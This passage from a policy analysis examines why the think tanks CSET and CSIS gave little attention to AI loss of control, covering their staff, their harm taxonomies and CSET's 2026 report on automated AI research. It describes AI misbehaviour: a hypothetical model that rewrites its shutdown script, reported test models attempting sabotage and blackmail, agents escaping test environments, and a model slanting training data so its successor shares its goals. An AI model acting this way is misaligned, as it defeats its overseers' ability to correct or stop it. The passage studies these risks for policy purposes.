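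Demand is also a poor guide to when research on loss of control is needed. Toner told ChinaTalk that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, which was not her best guess, governments would have no time to form a commission, write a report and debate it in the next legislative session. Officials usually ask think tanks for help in these ways, so a center that waited for them to ask about loss of control might be asked too late. For its first several years, CSET had enough money to do the research without waiting for a request.

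## Did the backgrounds of the staff decide the agenda?

Most of CSET's founders had worked in intelligence, defense, law or cyber policy, and only one came from an organization that worried about AI risk. Neither of the two people who have run the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS came from alignment research. The staff's careers are still a poor guide to which subjects the centers chose, even though one would expect people with these backgrounds to write about China and the military. Their careers are a better guide to what the centers said about the subjects they chose.

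### The two staffs

Open Philanthropy named eight members of CSET's founding team on its 2019 grant page. The table lists them and the two CSIS directors, whose earlier jobs appear in CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen* and CSIS's *Aalok Mehta*.

| Person | Role | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET, director | Head of IARPA; global health |
| Dewey Murdick | CSET, data science | Homeland Security, IARPA, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
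| William Hannas | CSET, lead analyst | CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology; taught Chinese and Korean |
| Helen Toner | CSET, strategy | AI policy at Open Philanthropy; research on Chinese AI |
| Tessa Baker | CSET, operations | Consultant to companies and federal agencies |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET, faculty fellow | Academic research on cybersecurity and statecraft |
| Jamie Baker | CSET, distinguished fellow | National Security Council; chief judge of the military appeals court |
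| Michael Sulmeyer | CSET, senior fellow | Cyber policy at the Pentagon and Harvard |
| Gregory Allen | CSIS, director from 2023 | Pentagon's Joint AI Center, CNAS, Blue Origin, Samsung, iRobot |
| Aalok Mehta | CSIS, director from 2025 | Google, OpenAI, White House, Federal Communications Commission, House staff |

Going by these biographies, Toner is the only one of the ten who had worked mainly on the risks of advanced AI, and she did so in policy and grants, not alignment research. Mehta is the next closest because of his policy jobs at Google and OpenAI, but he wrote his doctoral dissertation on AI competition between the United States and China. When CSIS appointed him, it announced an agenda of competing "across the full AI stack", managing AI's effects on workers and governing AI responsibly.

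A wider count at CSET gives a similar result. LittleSis, an online database of connections among powerful people, reproduces CSET's staff page from about spring 2020 in its entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University have/had a hierarchical relationship*. Of the 57 people listed, at least 15 had worked for an intelligence agency, the Defense Department or the armed forces, including two former principal deputy directors of national intelligence. Seven had ties to OpenAI, DeepMind or Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Only one biography mentions research on AI safety, that of Tim Rudner, a nonresident fellow who was still finishing his doctorate.

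CSET wanted roughly this mix. Toner told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that CSET loved to hire people from security studies, and that it was fine for research fellows to have learned about AI casually. CSET was also looking for a full-time specialist in machine learning. Meanwhile, it relied partly on two outside fellows at leading AI laboratories to catch silly mistakes.

### A China specialist at the "doomsday" forum

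On December 6, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held two private forums on AI, one on national security and one on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Allen and CSET's Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, attended the national security forum, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). CSET's Huey-Meei Chang attended the doomsday forum, along with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and senior scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic. Schumer opened that forum by giving each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AGI ending in catastrophe.

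In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) introduced themselves as analysts who monitor threats from Chinese AI. The CIA had previously employed them to collect Chinese scientific material from open sources and to teach document analysis, though Chang's CSET biography describes her earlier work as government contracts. They told the senators that "we have no solution to the problem of AI safety", but offered help with what they called the "calibration problem", the question of how fast the United States should develop AI, and how much risk it should take, when it doesn't know how fast China is moving.

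An official who does not know how far Chinese laboratories are behind American ones could rush for no reason or wait too long. Suppose an American laboratory could make a model much safer by testing it for another six months. If the best Chinese laboratory is two years behind, the delay does the United States little harm, but if the gap is three months, the Chinese laboratory may finish first, perhaps with less testing.

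Better information could therefore justify going slower. Hannas and Chang wanted data partly "so you do not run faster than needed", and also so that the United States would know when to talk to China if China took risks. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) had asked the forum whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI, and Hannas and Chang's concern also answered that question.

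Hannas and Chang were also disagreeing with their colleague Toner, who had co-written an article in *Foreign Affairs* that June with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. Hannas and Chang summarized the article as saying that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down temporarily for safety. They called this reasonable but asked how long the lead would last. They wrote that top Chinese language models were not far behind Western ones, and that China could profit from applications without having the best model. They added that China could copy or steal what it lacked, and that it was funding routes to AGI other than large language models.

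They argued that the United States could not answer the question because hardly anyone was looking. They estimated that it had fewer than 100 analysts who could both read Chinese and assess Chinese science and technology, while China had some 100,000 people monitoring foreign research. They proposed a national center to track rivals' technology through published sources. Congressional committees had liked the idea but could not agree on who should be responsible for the center.

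Calibration requires the official in the example to know more than the rival's speed. The official also has to know how dangerous the model is and how much six months of testing would help. Hannas and Chang wrote that the pace should depend "in part" on China, which leaves room for these other factors, but they proposed no way to measure them. They also thought that letting China move first was as dangerous as the AI safety problem "narrowly defined". That comparison is hard to make without some estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI.

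Their use of the word "aligns" shows the difference in outlook. They wanted AI safety to mean that liberal democracies, not the Chinese Communist Party, determine how AI aligns with human values. An alignment researcher would first ask how to make a system reliably follow anyone's values. If no one can do that, a country that builds the system first still can't choose its values and could be the first to lose control of it.

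Malo Bourgon, another guest at the forum, argued almost exactly this. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that developers "grow" modern AI systems more than they build them, and do not understand why the systems behave as they do. He wrote that making smarter-than-human AI with anything like that level of understanding would result in loss of control. He wanted a coalition of countries to agree not to build such systems until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

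Yet Bourgon also asked Congress for a bigger Commerce Department budget to enforce chip export controls, and for an office with the power to license frontier AI. Allen had asked a Senate subcommittee for both in September. Bourgon wanted chip controls so that countries outside the coalition could not train dangerous systems, while Allen mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. They came to the same two policies from very different careers, so background does not determine what someone will recommend. Background seems to have had more effect on which danger each of them described to the senators.

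### Hiring, skills and respect

A person's background can affect a think tank's agenda by shaping what they want to study, what they can do easily, and what their colleagues take seriously. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Hiring alone does not explain the choice of subjects, since several people with ties to AI safety wrote about something else. Carrick Flynn, who had helped start Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, wrote about export controls. Ding, from the same center, studied China's AI development. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at OpenAI, studied where AI researchers move. Rudner, who also had ties to AI safety, did write about it, as a co-author of the *Key Concepts* primers.

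Zachary Arnold, a former law firm associate who had specialized in project finance and environmental law, co-wrote *AI Accidents*, the CSET paper that came closest to discussing loss of control. Andrew Imbrie, who co-wrote CSET's first safety paper, had been a speechwriter for Secretary of State John Kerry.

Staff backgrounds don't explain CSET's best-known subject, chips, any better. Saif Khan, who led the chip research, had been an intellectual property lawyer with a master's degree in physics. LittleSis's copy of his biography mentions software and machine learning, but neither semiconductors nor export controls. Physics and patent law were surely useful, but he seems to have learned much of the subject on the job. CSET could presumably have had an equally capable person spend two years learning about loss of control.

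Staff skills had a clearer effect on the agenda. CSET hired Ben Murphy, who had spent 14 years at the CIA, to lead its translations from Chinese. Of the 49 entries sampled from its publication list, 17 were translations. Someone hired to translate Chinese documents will produce translations every month, whatever the center's other priorities.

Hannas and Chang are an example of this effect. Hannas and three CSET colleagues proposed a national center for analyzing foreign technology in September 2020, more than three years before the doomsday forum. So they already had an answer for the senators, and it matched what they knew how to do. The proposal was sensible, but an analyst with their skills could have made it at a hearing on almost any technology.

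CSET's data team had a similar influence. In CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice in the AI safety debate*, Toner calls this team "the core" of the center's model. She said in 2019 that it would gather research papers, investment records, job postings and résumés. An analyst can use these to count the AI researchers who leave China, but they are little help in predicting whether a future model would resist being switched off.

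In his *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* to the national security forum, Allen, of CSIS, offered a perspective "informed by my experience" of speeding up the military's adoption of AI in his previous job. He wrote that Pentagon rules and procedures were a bigger obstacle than the state of the technology, so "we do not need to wait for a future AI breakthrough". He asked Congress to pay for shared computing infrastructure, create formal programs for the most promising uses, let commanders in the field give developers more feedback, and reward technical experts with promotion.

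The statement does not discuss loss of control, but the forum was about national security, so this omission is weak evidence. Allen's appearance at an event of FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, in February 2025 is stronger evidence, because he spoke on much the same subjects to an audience interested in AI safety. The summary of *Fireside Chat with Gregory Allen* (Allen, 2025) covers autonomous weapons, military networks, competition with China, and the difficulty of using AI ethically in global security.

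It is harder to document what colleagues respected, and the best evidence comes from Toner. In 2019 she told Wiblin and Harris that the idea of machines that could reason as generally as people was interesting to read about on weekends but "not something that I consider in my day job". She said there was "a healthy skepticism" about the idea in Washington, and that it wasn't in CSET's "wheelhouse" because the center worked on decisions coming up soon.

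Six years later, she told ChinaTalk that she had her "feet in two worlds". She came from the AI safety community, but most of her team at CSET was "not 'AGI-pilled'", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. She said CSET had done plenty of work on scaling and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but "not the 'OMG AGI' work".

This remark describes the staff of 2025, not the people who planned CSET's first papers. A researcher can also doubt that AGI is near and still worry about losing control of a less capable system. And Toner published several papers on AI safety despite the skeptics at CSET.

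The wish to be respected in Washington may instead have limited how far those papers went. Washington was still uncomfortable with the subject at the end of 2023, when Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported a common view that doomsday scenarios were a distraction, or a scare tactic that would help big companies. According to Miller, some people found it "surreal" that p(doom) came up in a Senate forum at all. Two years earlier, when the subject seemed even stranger, the same discomfort may have kept Arnold and Toner from saying more in *AI Accidents* about systems that learn to resist control. Hiring and skills can't explain why they didn't say more, since Toner knew the subject well.

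### The founders knew about the risk

Matheny and Toner helped decide whom CSET hired, and they already knew about AI risk. Matheny had made his program managers at IARPA think through how new technology could go wrong. Toner had advised on AI policy at a funder that took the danger seriously, and she later served on OpenAI's board. If they filled CSET with former intelligence officers and data scientists, the staff's backgrounds were largely a result of the agenda rather than its cause.

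Toner's choices support this view. She was the founder who came from the AI safety community, but she told Wiblin and Harris that she had been interested in AI and national security for some years, because the subject seemed important and "relatively concrete and tractable". When they spoke, she was about to start a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown.

She had not dropped safety either. In 2019 CSET recommended that NIST, the federal standards agency, build a national testbed for AI and develop technical standards for safety and reliability. The founders had probably turned their concern about AI risk into something an agency could do.

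The objection is convincing for CSET's first two years. It is weaker after Matheny left in 2021, because many of the people hired under him stayed and kept doing what they were good at. Hannas was still testifying about China's acquisition of technology in 2025. Khan's example suggests that researchers could change subjects if asked, but a specialist in Chinese sources has little reason to change while officials keep asking about China. When Toner wanted more work on frontier AI in 2025, CSET set out to hire someone for it.

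CSIS had no founder like Toner, so the career of the director of its AI project probably mattered more. CSIS recruited Allen from the Pentagon to run a project on AI governance (CSIS 2022). That title was broad enough to include loss of control, but he became known for his work on chips. He left in 2026 and founded Decision Tree Research, which SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry event, describes as a firm focused on "the geopolitics of strategic technologies". He kept the same subjects after leaving, which suggests that they had been his choice at least as much as CSIS's.

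## Did the centers' standards of evidence shut the subject out?

CSET's standards of evidence kept loss of control out of its research on AI incidents, but the center relaxed those standards when its analysts wrote about China's pursuit of AGI. They relied on expert judgment and statements of intent, and argued that even a small chance of catastrophe justified keeping watch. The standards therefore cannot fully explain why CSET wrote so little about loss of control.

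### What a data-driven center counts

CSET prefers to study activities that leave a record. Its *Peer Watch* page lists budgets, investment patterns, patent trends and talent recruitment, which the team studies in the original languages. Other teams count defense contracts and scientific papers, and Khan's work on chips relied on market data. For 2026, CSET planned a public tool for exploring patents and a dataset on more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors.

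Records like these need a lot of cleaning. A list of employers may include both "Google London" and "DeepMind", for example, and anyone counting Google's staff has to match both to Google. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET's data team had used language models to do this matching far better than before. She thought a large team should concentrate on work of this kind, which one person would struggle to do and check.

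That is a sensible use of a think tank's money, but it also gives the staff a reason to prefer questions they can answer with their data. In 2021 there was hardly any data on AI systems escaping human control.

CSIS's standards are harder to determine. Toner said that CSIS now does more translations and data visualizations, which she considers core to CSET's approach. But Allen cited Demis Hassabis's forecast of human-level AI when he argued for chip controls in the Senate, so CSIS evidently accepted forecasts about very capable AI too.

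### How CSET defines AI harm

CSET turned to the AI Incident Database for evidence of AI going wrong. The database is a public collection of news stories and other reports run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. CSET annotators spent a year working through about 100 incidents. Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow at CSET, and Heather Frase, who led its work on AI assessment, then proposed a standard way to classify incidents in their paper *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023).

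CSET defines AI harm as a case in which an *entity* experiences a *harm event or harm issue* that someone can *directly link* to the behavior of an *AI system*. A case must have all four elements. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

A direct link means the harm would not have happened if the AI had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm. They do count the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software struggled to recognize a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

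They also separate tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or property damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. An outsider can verify tangible harm, but annotators often disagreed about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that a disappointment, while others might say it harmed the fans or the referee by distressing them.

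Tangible harm can be actual or potential. Hoffmann and Frase imagine a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the intersection is empty, the failure is a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt someone later.

The 2023 framework did not measure how severe a harm was or how many people it affected, so scraped skin and a death both counted as tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add both measures. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which builds on CSET's categories, has five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, but it too rates only individual incidents from the database.

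### Six ways AI causes harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the same database, which had by then grown from about 540 incidents to more than 1,200. Hoffmann traced the "chain of harm", the events that led from the AI's deployment to the damage, in more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns, three intentional and three unintentional, and then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

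| Mechanism | Intentional? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Yes | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Users tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules |
| AI failures | No | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | No | Reviewers who trusted voice software that had flagged 97 percent of English tests as suspicious |
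| Integration harm | No | A gunshot detector in Chicago that kept police so busy that they answered emergency calls more slowly |

AI failures were the most common category, with 89 of the 200 incidents. There is no category for loss of control, and the closest is failures of human oversight. Hoffmann describes car crashes in which driver-assistance systems handed control back to drivers less than a second before impact. The drivers could not regain control in time, but the systems were not resisting them. A model that did resist its operators would probably go under AI failures, alongside the Arkansas algorithm.

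Hoffmann concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, and that policymakers who concentrate on the most advanced AI will neglect much of the damage. This is a fair reading of the past and useful advice about everyday harm. But simple systems had more time to cause incidents, because companies and governments had been using them for years before the most capable ones existed. The finding is also weak evidence about loss of control, because a system has to be quite capable before it can evade the people in charge of it.

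Hoffmann acknowledges that the database depends on journalism and so overrepresents incidents that attract attention. The study also leaves out harms that do not happen as separate incidents, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in education. For the same reason, it would leave out a government's gradual handover of its decisions to software.

### What happens to a model that resists shutdown?

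Suppose a company's researchers test a model on a sealed computer system. They give it a long task and tell it that a script will shut it down before it finishes. The model rewrites the script and keeps working. The researchers cut the power and publish what happened. This test is invented, but an annotator following CSET's rules could assess it like this:

1. **Is there an AI system?** Yes. CSET counts machines that learn to do things that normally take human intelligence.
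2. **Is there a direct link to its behavior?** Yes. The script would have worked if the model had left it alone.
3. **Was there a harm event or a harm issue?** There was no event, because the model damaged nothing outside the test. There was no near miss either, because the system was sealed. There might be a harm issue, since Hoffmann and Frase include faults that developers find in testing, such as self-driving cars' trouble seeing in snow.
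4. **Did a specific entity experience it?** No. The potential victims are whoever might one day depend on a model like this.

The finding about resisting shutdown fails the framework's last step, the test for harm. In CSET's version, tangible harm must affect a specific entity that someone could in principle identify. Annotators for the AI Incident Database must answer "No" if they can describe the victims only as a class. The rules for intangible harm are less strict about identifying victims, but the only intangible harms CSET tracked were harmful content, discrimination and violations of rights, which don't include resisting shutdown.

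An annotator could object that Hoffmann and Frase call the car at the empty intersection a harm issue, though it has no identifiable victim either. If this argument succeeded, the annotator would record the finding as a potential harm of unstated severity. The annotator would also mark it as a developer's test in controlled conditions, which the charts describe as less likely to expose anyone to harm.

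CSET could have chosen different rules. Hoffmann and Frase invite users to redefine "entity" and add their own categories, and they suggest that a vehicle repair depot might count lost time as a harm. A researcher could just as easily have added a category for operators who lose control of a system. Demand affected even the categories CSET used to count harm. Hoffmann and Frase chose their three intangible harms partly because these occurred fairly often in the database, and partly because they were "of significant interest to the larger AI and policy community".

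The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would fit the same rules much better, because it had a named victim and a clear link to what the models did. Although Hugging Face deflected the attack, an annotator could record it at least as a harm issue. CSET's scheme can therefore count loss of control once it reaches the outside world, but it tends to exclude the laboratory warnings that come first.

### Multiplying a small chance by a large loss

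People who worry about loss of control usually reason from expected value. They multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability, and then compare the results. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- Faulty driver-assistance software kills 100 people a year, or 1,000 over ten years.
- There is a 0.1 percent chance that, within the same ten years, people lose control of an AI system and 100 million die. The expected loss is 0.001 × 100,000,000, or 100,000 deaths.

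By this calculation, loss of control is 100 times worse than the faulty cars. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, an incident database would show 1,000 deaths from the cars after ten years and none from loss of control.

The answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the expected loss falls to 100 deaths, a tenth of the expected loss from the cars. The two risks are equal at one in 100,000, and no existing record of incidents can show whether the true probability is higher or lower than that. A think tank would also have to estimate how much its research could reduce each risk, which might matter as much as the size of the risk.

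### Should a center wait for incidents?

Strict standards protect a center's credibility. Anyone can win an argument about expected value by naming a large enough loss, and a skeptical official can't check the probability the way they can check an incident. Incident research also draws attention to people AI has already hurt. In Arkansas, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error in the home care algorithm until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it.

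Evidence can also stop governments from overreacting. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) gives the example of the "missile gap", the alleged Soviet lead in missiles that alarmed Americans in the 1950s and 1960s. Hannas, Chang and colleagues feared that hype about Chinese AI could similarly start a dangerous and unnecessary arms race. Toner told ChinaTalk, more broadly, that people who don't know what is going on will try things that backfire.

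Waiting for incidents is risky because the first one large enough to convince anyone might be a permanent loss of control. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster were 1 percent every year, ten years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time. That chance may also change, because each generation of models can do more than the last.

Arnold and Toner built *AI Accidents* around hypothetical scenarios in 2021, so CSET's standards at the time allowed researchers to describe disasters that had not happened. Those scenarios had precedents in older technology, but an AI system that learned to resist its operators had no similar precedent.

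Toner's explanation is that the evidence has changed. She told ChinaTalk in 2025 that there had been a "giant gulf" between the AI systems people can "touch and test" and hypothetical worries about future AGI. She said the gulf had shrunk in two years. Researchers could now study current systems and extrapolate to future ones, which made the topic "amenable to CSET's evidence-based methods".

She preferred to call this topic frontier AI because she found the concept of AGI "messy and contested". She wanted CSET to consider the possibility that AGI or superintelligence would arrive soon enough to matter for policy, but said the work would not be "CSET predicts AGI in 2027".

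Toner's account is the best direct evidence that standards mattered, because she co-wrote much of CSET's early safety work and now runs the center. It also fits the evidence available in 2021. The misbehaving laboratory systems described in *AI Accidents* were far from being able to defy a government. By 2025, researchers had seen advanced models attempt sabotage and blackmail in tests.

But Toner's preferences did not depend only on evidence. She expected AI to stay "jagged", very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. She thought people who predict that AI will automate everything focus on "abstract problems like alignment" and neglect the practical details of how people and machines will work together. Someone with that view would probably give loss of control a limited share of a research budget even if the evidence for it were good.

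Extrapolating from test results also requires judgment. A test can show that a model will sabotage a shutdown script in a laboratory, but a researcher still has to decide whether a more capable model would do the same in ordinary use, and whether it would succeed. CSET's China analysts had been making judgments at least as uncertain for years.

### Forecasts about China

In their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues proposed a "watchboard" to alert officials as China moved toward general AI, their preferred term for broadly capable systems that can handle unfamiliar situations. They profiled about 30 institutions. They conceded that nobody knew when or where advanced AI would arrive, or even what it would be, because there were "no precedents, no metrics to measure progress", but they still recommended a standing team of linguists, analysts and engineers to watch for it.

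One of their reasons was an expected-value argument that even if the chance of "runaway AI" is low, the consequences may be grave enough to justify strong efforts to prevent it, as with a meteor strike. They also listed keywords for analysts to search for in Chinese documents, including "control problem", "recursive self-improvement" and "perverse instantiation" (when a system achieves its goal in a way that nobody wanted). So CSET's research did use the vocabulary of loss of control, as clues to what Chinese laboratories were doing. Toner was the study's "red teamer", whose job was to challenge it.

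The evidence could be quite circumstantial. Xiamen University hosted a project to build an artificial brain until 2011. Ten years later, Hannas and colleagues looked for signs that the university was working on AGI again. They found a professor who had called one technical problem the "key to AGI", conference slides on how to define AGI, a visiting professor known for AGI research, and 93 papers written with the Chinese company Tencent. They did not find an active AGI program, but concluded that the university was moving back toward AGI research and might never have stopped.

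A year later, CSET tested Chinese claims about AGI against the scientific literature. For *China's Cognitive AI Research*, its analysts collected 850 papers by scientists affiliated with Chinese institutions on topics that might lead to AGI, from robot navigation to brain-like chips. They concluded that China's effort was genuine. They offered their data for inspection, but admitted that they had chosen the papers using expert opinion that outsiders could not reproduce. They also acknowledged that they had assumed AGI would come from imitating human cognition, which might not be the most likely route.

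The 850 papers show that Chinese scientists were working on these subjects, but not that they would succeed or what would follow if they did. The Peer Watch team nevertheless kept warning about the subject. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025) called Wuhan an alternative "springboard" to AGI, and CSET's annual report for that year says the team was "raising the banner" about China's aggressive pursuit of AGI. In October, Hoffmann advised policymakers not to judge risk mainly by a model's capabilities. The two teams were studying different questions, but they evidently had different standards for when to warn about advanced AI.

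CSET published without waiting for other specialists to agree on how much AGI matters to Beijing. An essay in The Wire China calls the idea of a US-China race to AGI "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary.

### Did forecasts about rivals get easier treatment?

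The answer depends on which claim about China one has in mind.

| Claim | What researchers could observe by 2025 | What they still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies sell AI to the Chinese military | Thousands of contract notices | Whether the public notices are typical |
| China is pursuing AGI | Papers, institutes, public statements | Which research leads to AGI |
| AGI would give China a lasting advantage | Very little | Whether and when AGI will arrive, and what it would do |
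| AI models sometimes resist their operators | Laboratory tests | Whether they would do so in ordinary use |
| People could lose control of advanced AI | Very little | Whether such systems will arrive, and whether safeguards would hold |

CSET was careful in its work on contracts and in most of its work on chips. Its claim that China is pursuing AGI has about as much support as the claim that models sometimes resist their operators. Both rest on what researchers have observed, though CSET had its evidence about China several years earlier. Claims about what advanced AI would eventually do are speculative, both the one about China and the one about loss of control. CSET often used the first to explain why its research mattered, and seldom used the second.

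There are some good reasons for the difference. Intelligence analysts have to warn of an attack before it happens, and they have long worked with incomplete evidence because rivals hide what they are doing. Chinese scientists also had budgets and buildings, and had said publicly that they wanted to build general AI. A future system that resists its operators has none of these, so an analyst has much less to investigate.

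The companies that might build such a system were easy to find, however. OpenAI and DeepMind had said publicly that they wanted to build AGI, and they published a lot of research. CSET could have made a watchboard to track their growth in compute, their efforts to automate AI research and reports of their models evading oversight. It could also have surveyed experts. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues asked Chinese AI researchers when they expected AGI, and the generalists split evenly between five to ten years and more than ten. A similar survey about loss of control would have been no harder to run.

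Hannas and colleagues came close to proposing something like this. They wrote that many countries, including the United States, could create advanced AI with "unknown and potentially catastrophic risks", and they hoped the project would eventually monitor every developer in the world. They gave several reasons for starting with China, including its ambition to lead in AI, its poor record of sharing information after disasters, and the practical consideration that China topics "draw the most attention and hence are more likely to be funded".

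## What changed at the two centers after 2023?

CSET turned toward frontier AI in 2024 and 2025, before AI agents began breaking out of test environments in the summer of 2026. CSIS mostly followed the subject as policy news until those breakouts, then gave it far more attention. Most researchers at both centers kept studying what they had studied before.

### First steps in 2024 and 2025

Toner was involved in most of CSET's early moves. In July 2024 she and Thomas Woodside published *Evaluating Large Language Models*. That September a Senate committee asked her what Congress might get wrong about AI if it listened only to chief executives and lobbyists. In *Helen Toner*, an essay for Fortune, Toner (2026) recalled answering that people in Washington find it hard to grasp what the leading companies are trying to do. She wrote that the companies want to build machines that can outthink and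 outmaneuver any human, and that they do not know whether they will be able to steer them.

CSET also published a report on AI agents in 2024, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*. An agent is an AI system that acts, for example by operating a computer, rather than only answering questions. Agents make loss of control much easier to imagine because they can delete files or break into a server, while a chatbot that misbehaves produces bad text. CSET later cited the report, along with its early work on chips, as proof that it had spotted important subjects before others.

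The CSIS work closest to the subject was a set of recommendations, published by November 2024, for the international network of AI safety institutes. Several governments had set up these institutes to test advanced models. Such recommendations can help someone who worries about loss of control, but CSIS could make them without taking a view on how likely loss of control is.

On CSIS's *AI Policy Podcast*, Allen covered safety when it was in the news. In June 2025 he discussed the American institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped "safety". Earlier that month, an episode on a budget bill in Congress ended with six and a half minutes on safety problems in Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest model.

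In July 2025 CSET held its closed workshop on automated AI research, a day-and-a-half meeting of people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Toner helped organize it and became interim executive director less than two months later. CSET's shift therefore began before she took charge, but she already had influence there.

Her appointment did lead CSET to give the subject higher priority. Toner and Cara LaPointe, CSET's new director of analysis, reviewed the center's strategy that fall. CSET made frontier AI one of its four priorities for 2026 and set out to hire a specialist in it.

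### *When AI Builds AI*

The workshop led to CSET's most direct treatment of loss of control so far, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026). The paper defined automated AI research as any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI, which companies were already doing. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another was using his company's internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

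The report has five main findings:

1. Automated AI research could produce a major strategic surprise. Experts disagree on how likely this is, but AI research could speed up dramatically and yield systems that pose extreme risks, so governments should prepare now.
2. Frontier AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, and they often use new models internally before releasing them.
3. Experts disagree about how fast automation will go and how much it will matter, and new data may not settle the argument.
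4. Better measurements would be valuable anyway, because the existing ones are not good enough to follow or forecast what is happening.
5. Carefully designed transparency rules could provide better information. Outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to tell them.

Although their center prides itself on data, Toner and colleagues conceded in the third finding that the data might not show in advance whether a danger was coming, and they told policymakers to prepare for it anyway.

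They saw two ways automating AI research could make AI riskier. People would understand less of the research, because AI systems would do more of it and competing companies would leave less time to check it. Progress would also be faster, giving companies and governments less time to notice a problem and respond.

Misaligned systems come up under the first of these. A model might acquire unwanted goals by accident during training, or because someone malicious put them there. If it also did much of a company's research with little supervision, it might use that research to pursue its own goals. For example, a model that writes training data for its successor could slant the data so that the successor shares its goals.

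The passage is brief and hedged. Toner and colleagues introduced the idea with "more speculatively" and attributed it to "several attendees", which is reasonable caution in a report on a meeting whose participants disagreed. Elsewhere they quoted a warning from leading scientists about "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", which could end in human extinction. Still, CSET described a mechanism in 2026, whereas *AI Accidents* had mentioned a system that learns to resist control in only one sentence, without explaining how that might happen.

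CSET relied heavily on outsiders for this work. Only three of the report's 14 authors held positions at CSET when it came out, and one of those was a summer research assistant. A fourth author, Kendrea Beers, had left CSET in October. The others included the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and a researcher from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress in AI. CSET did not have enough specialists of its own in the subject, but it could invite others for a day and a half and write up what they said.

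One of the outside organizers was Saif Khan, who had led CSET's early research on chips and had since joined the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The report's policy section also deals with chips, and it gives export controls an additional purpose. If AI systems do the research, the company or country with the most compute can run the most copies of them, so controls on compute could slow competitors down.

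### Why the experts disagreed

Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress toward AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off earlier. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works. The report describes four:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research. At first this makes progress perhaps 20 percent faster, but better AI then does more of the work, and the gain grows to 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. Human involvement falls toward zero.
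- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research here too, but each improvement is too small to fuel the next one, and progress levels off.
- **Bottleneck:** AI automates some tasks but not others, and the remaining tasks limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs something new that only people can do.

The bottleneck picture comes from Amdahl's law, a principle of computer science. Suppose a research project takes ten months, with eight spent writing code and running experiments and two spent deciding what to study. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the project takes 0.08 + 2 = 2.08 months, which is less than five times faster overall. Even if the first part took no time, the other two months would remain, so the project could never be more than five times faster. Someone who believes AI will soon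 also decide what to study will not expect this limit.

Each camp can explain away evidence that favors the other. In 2025 AI models were still bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. When AI took over more research tasks, people who expected slow progress could reply that these were the easy ones, because they had clear descriptions and checkable results.

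Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the laboratory. An AI that is excellent at AI research might quickly become good at biology, business and persuasion. Or it might need a lot of new data for each field and have to learn by trial and error, as human experts often do. In that case, any large effect on the rest of the world would come some time after the automation of AI companies, and governments could use that time to respond.

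### What CSET wanted to measure

Toner and colleagues proposed three kinds of indicators.

| Kind | Examples | Main weakness |
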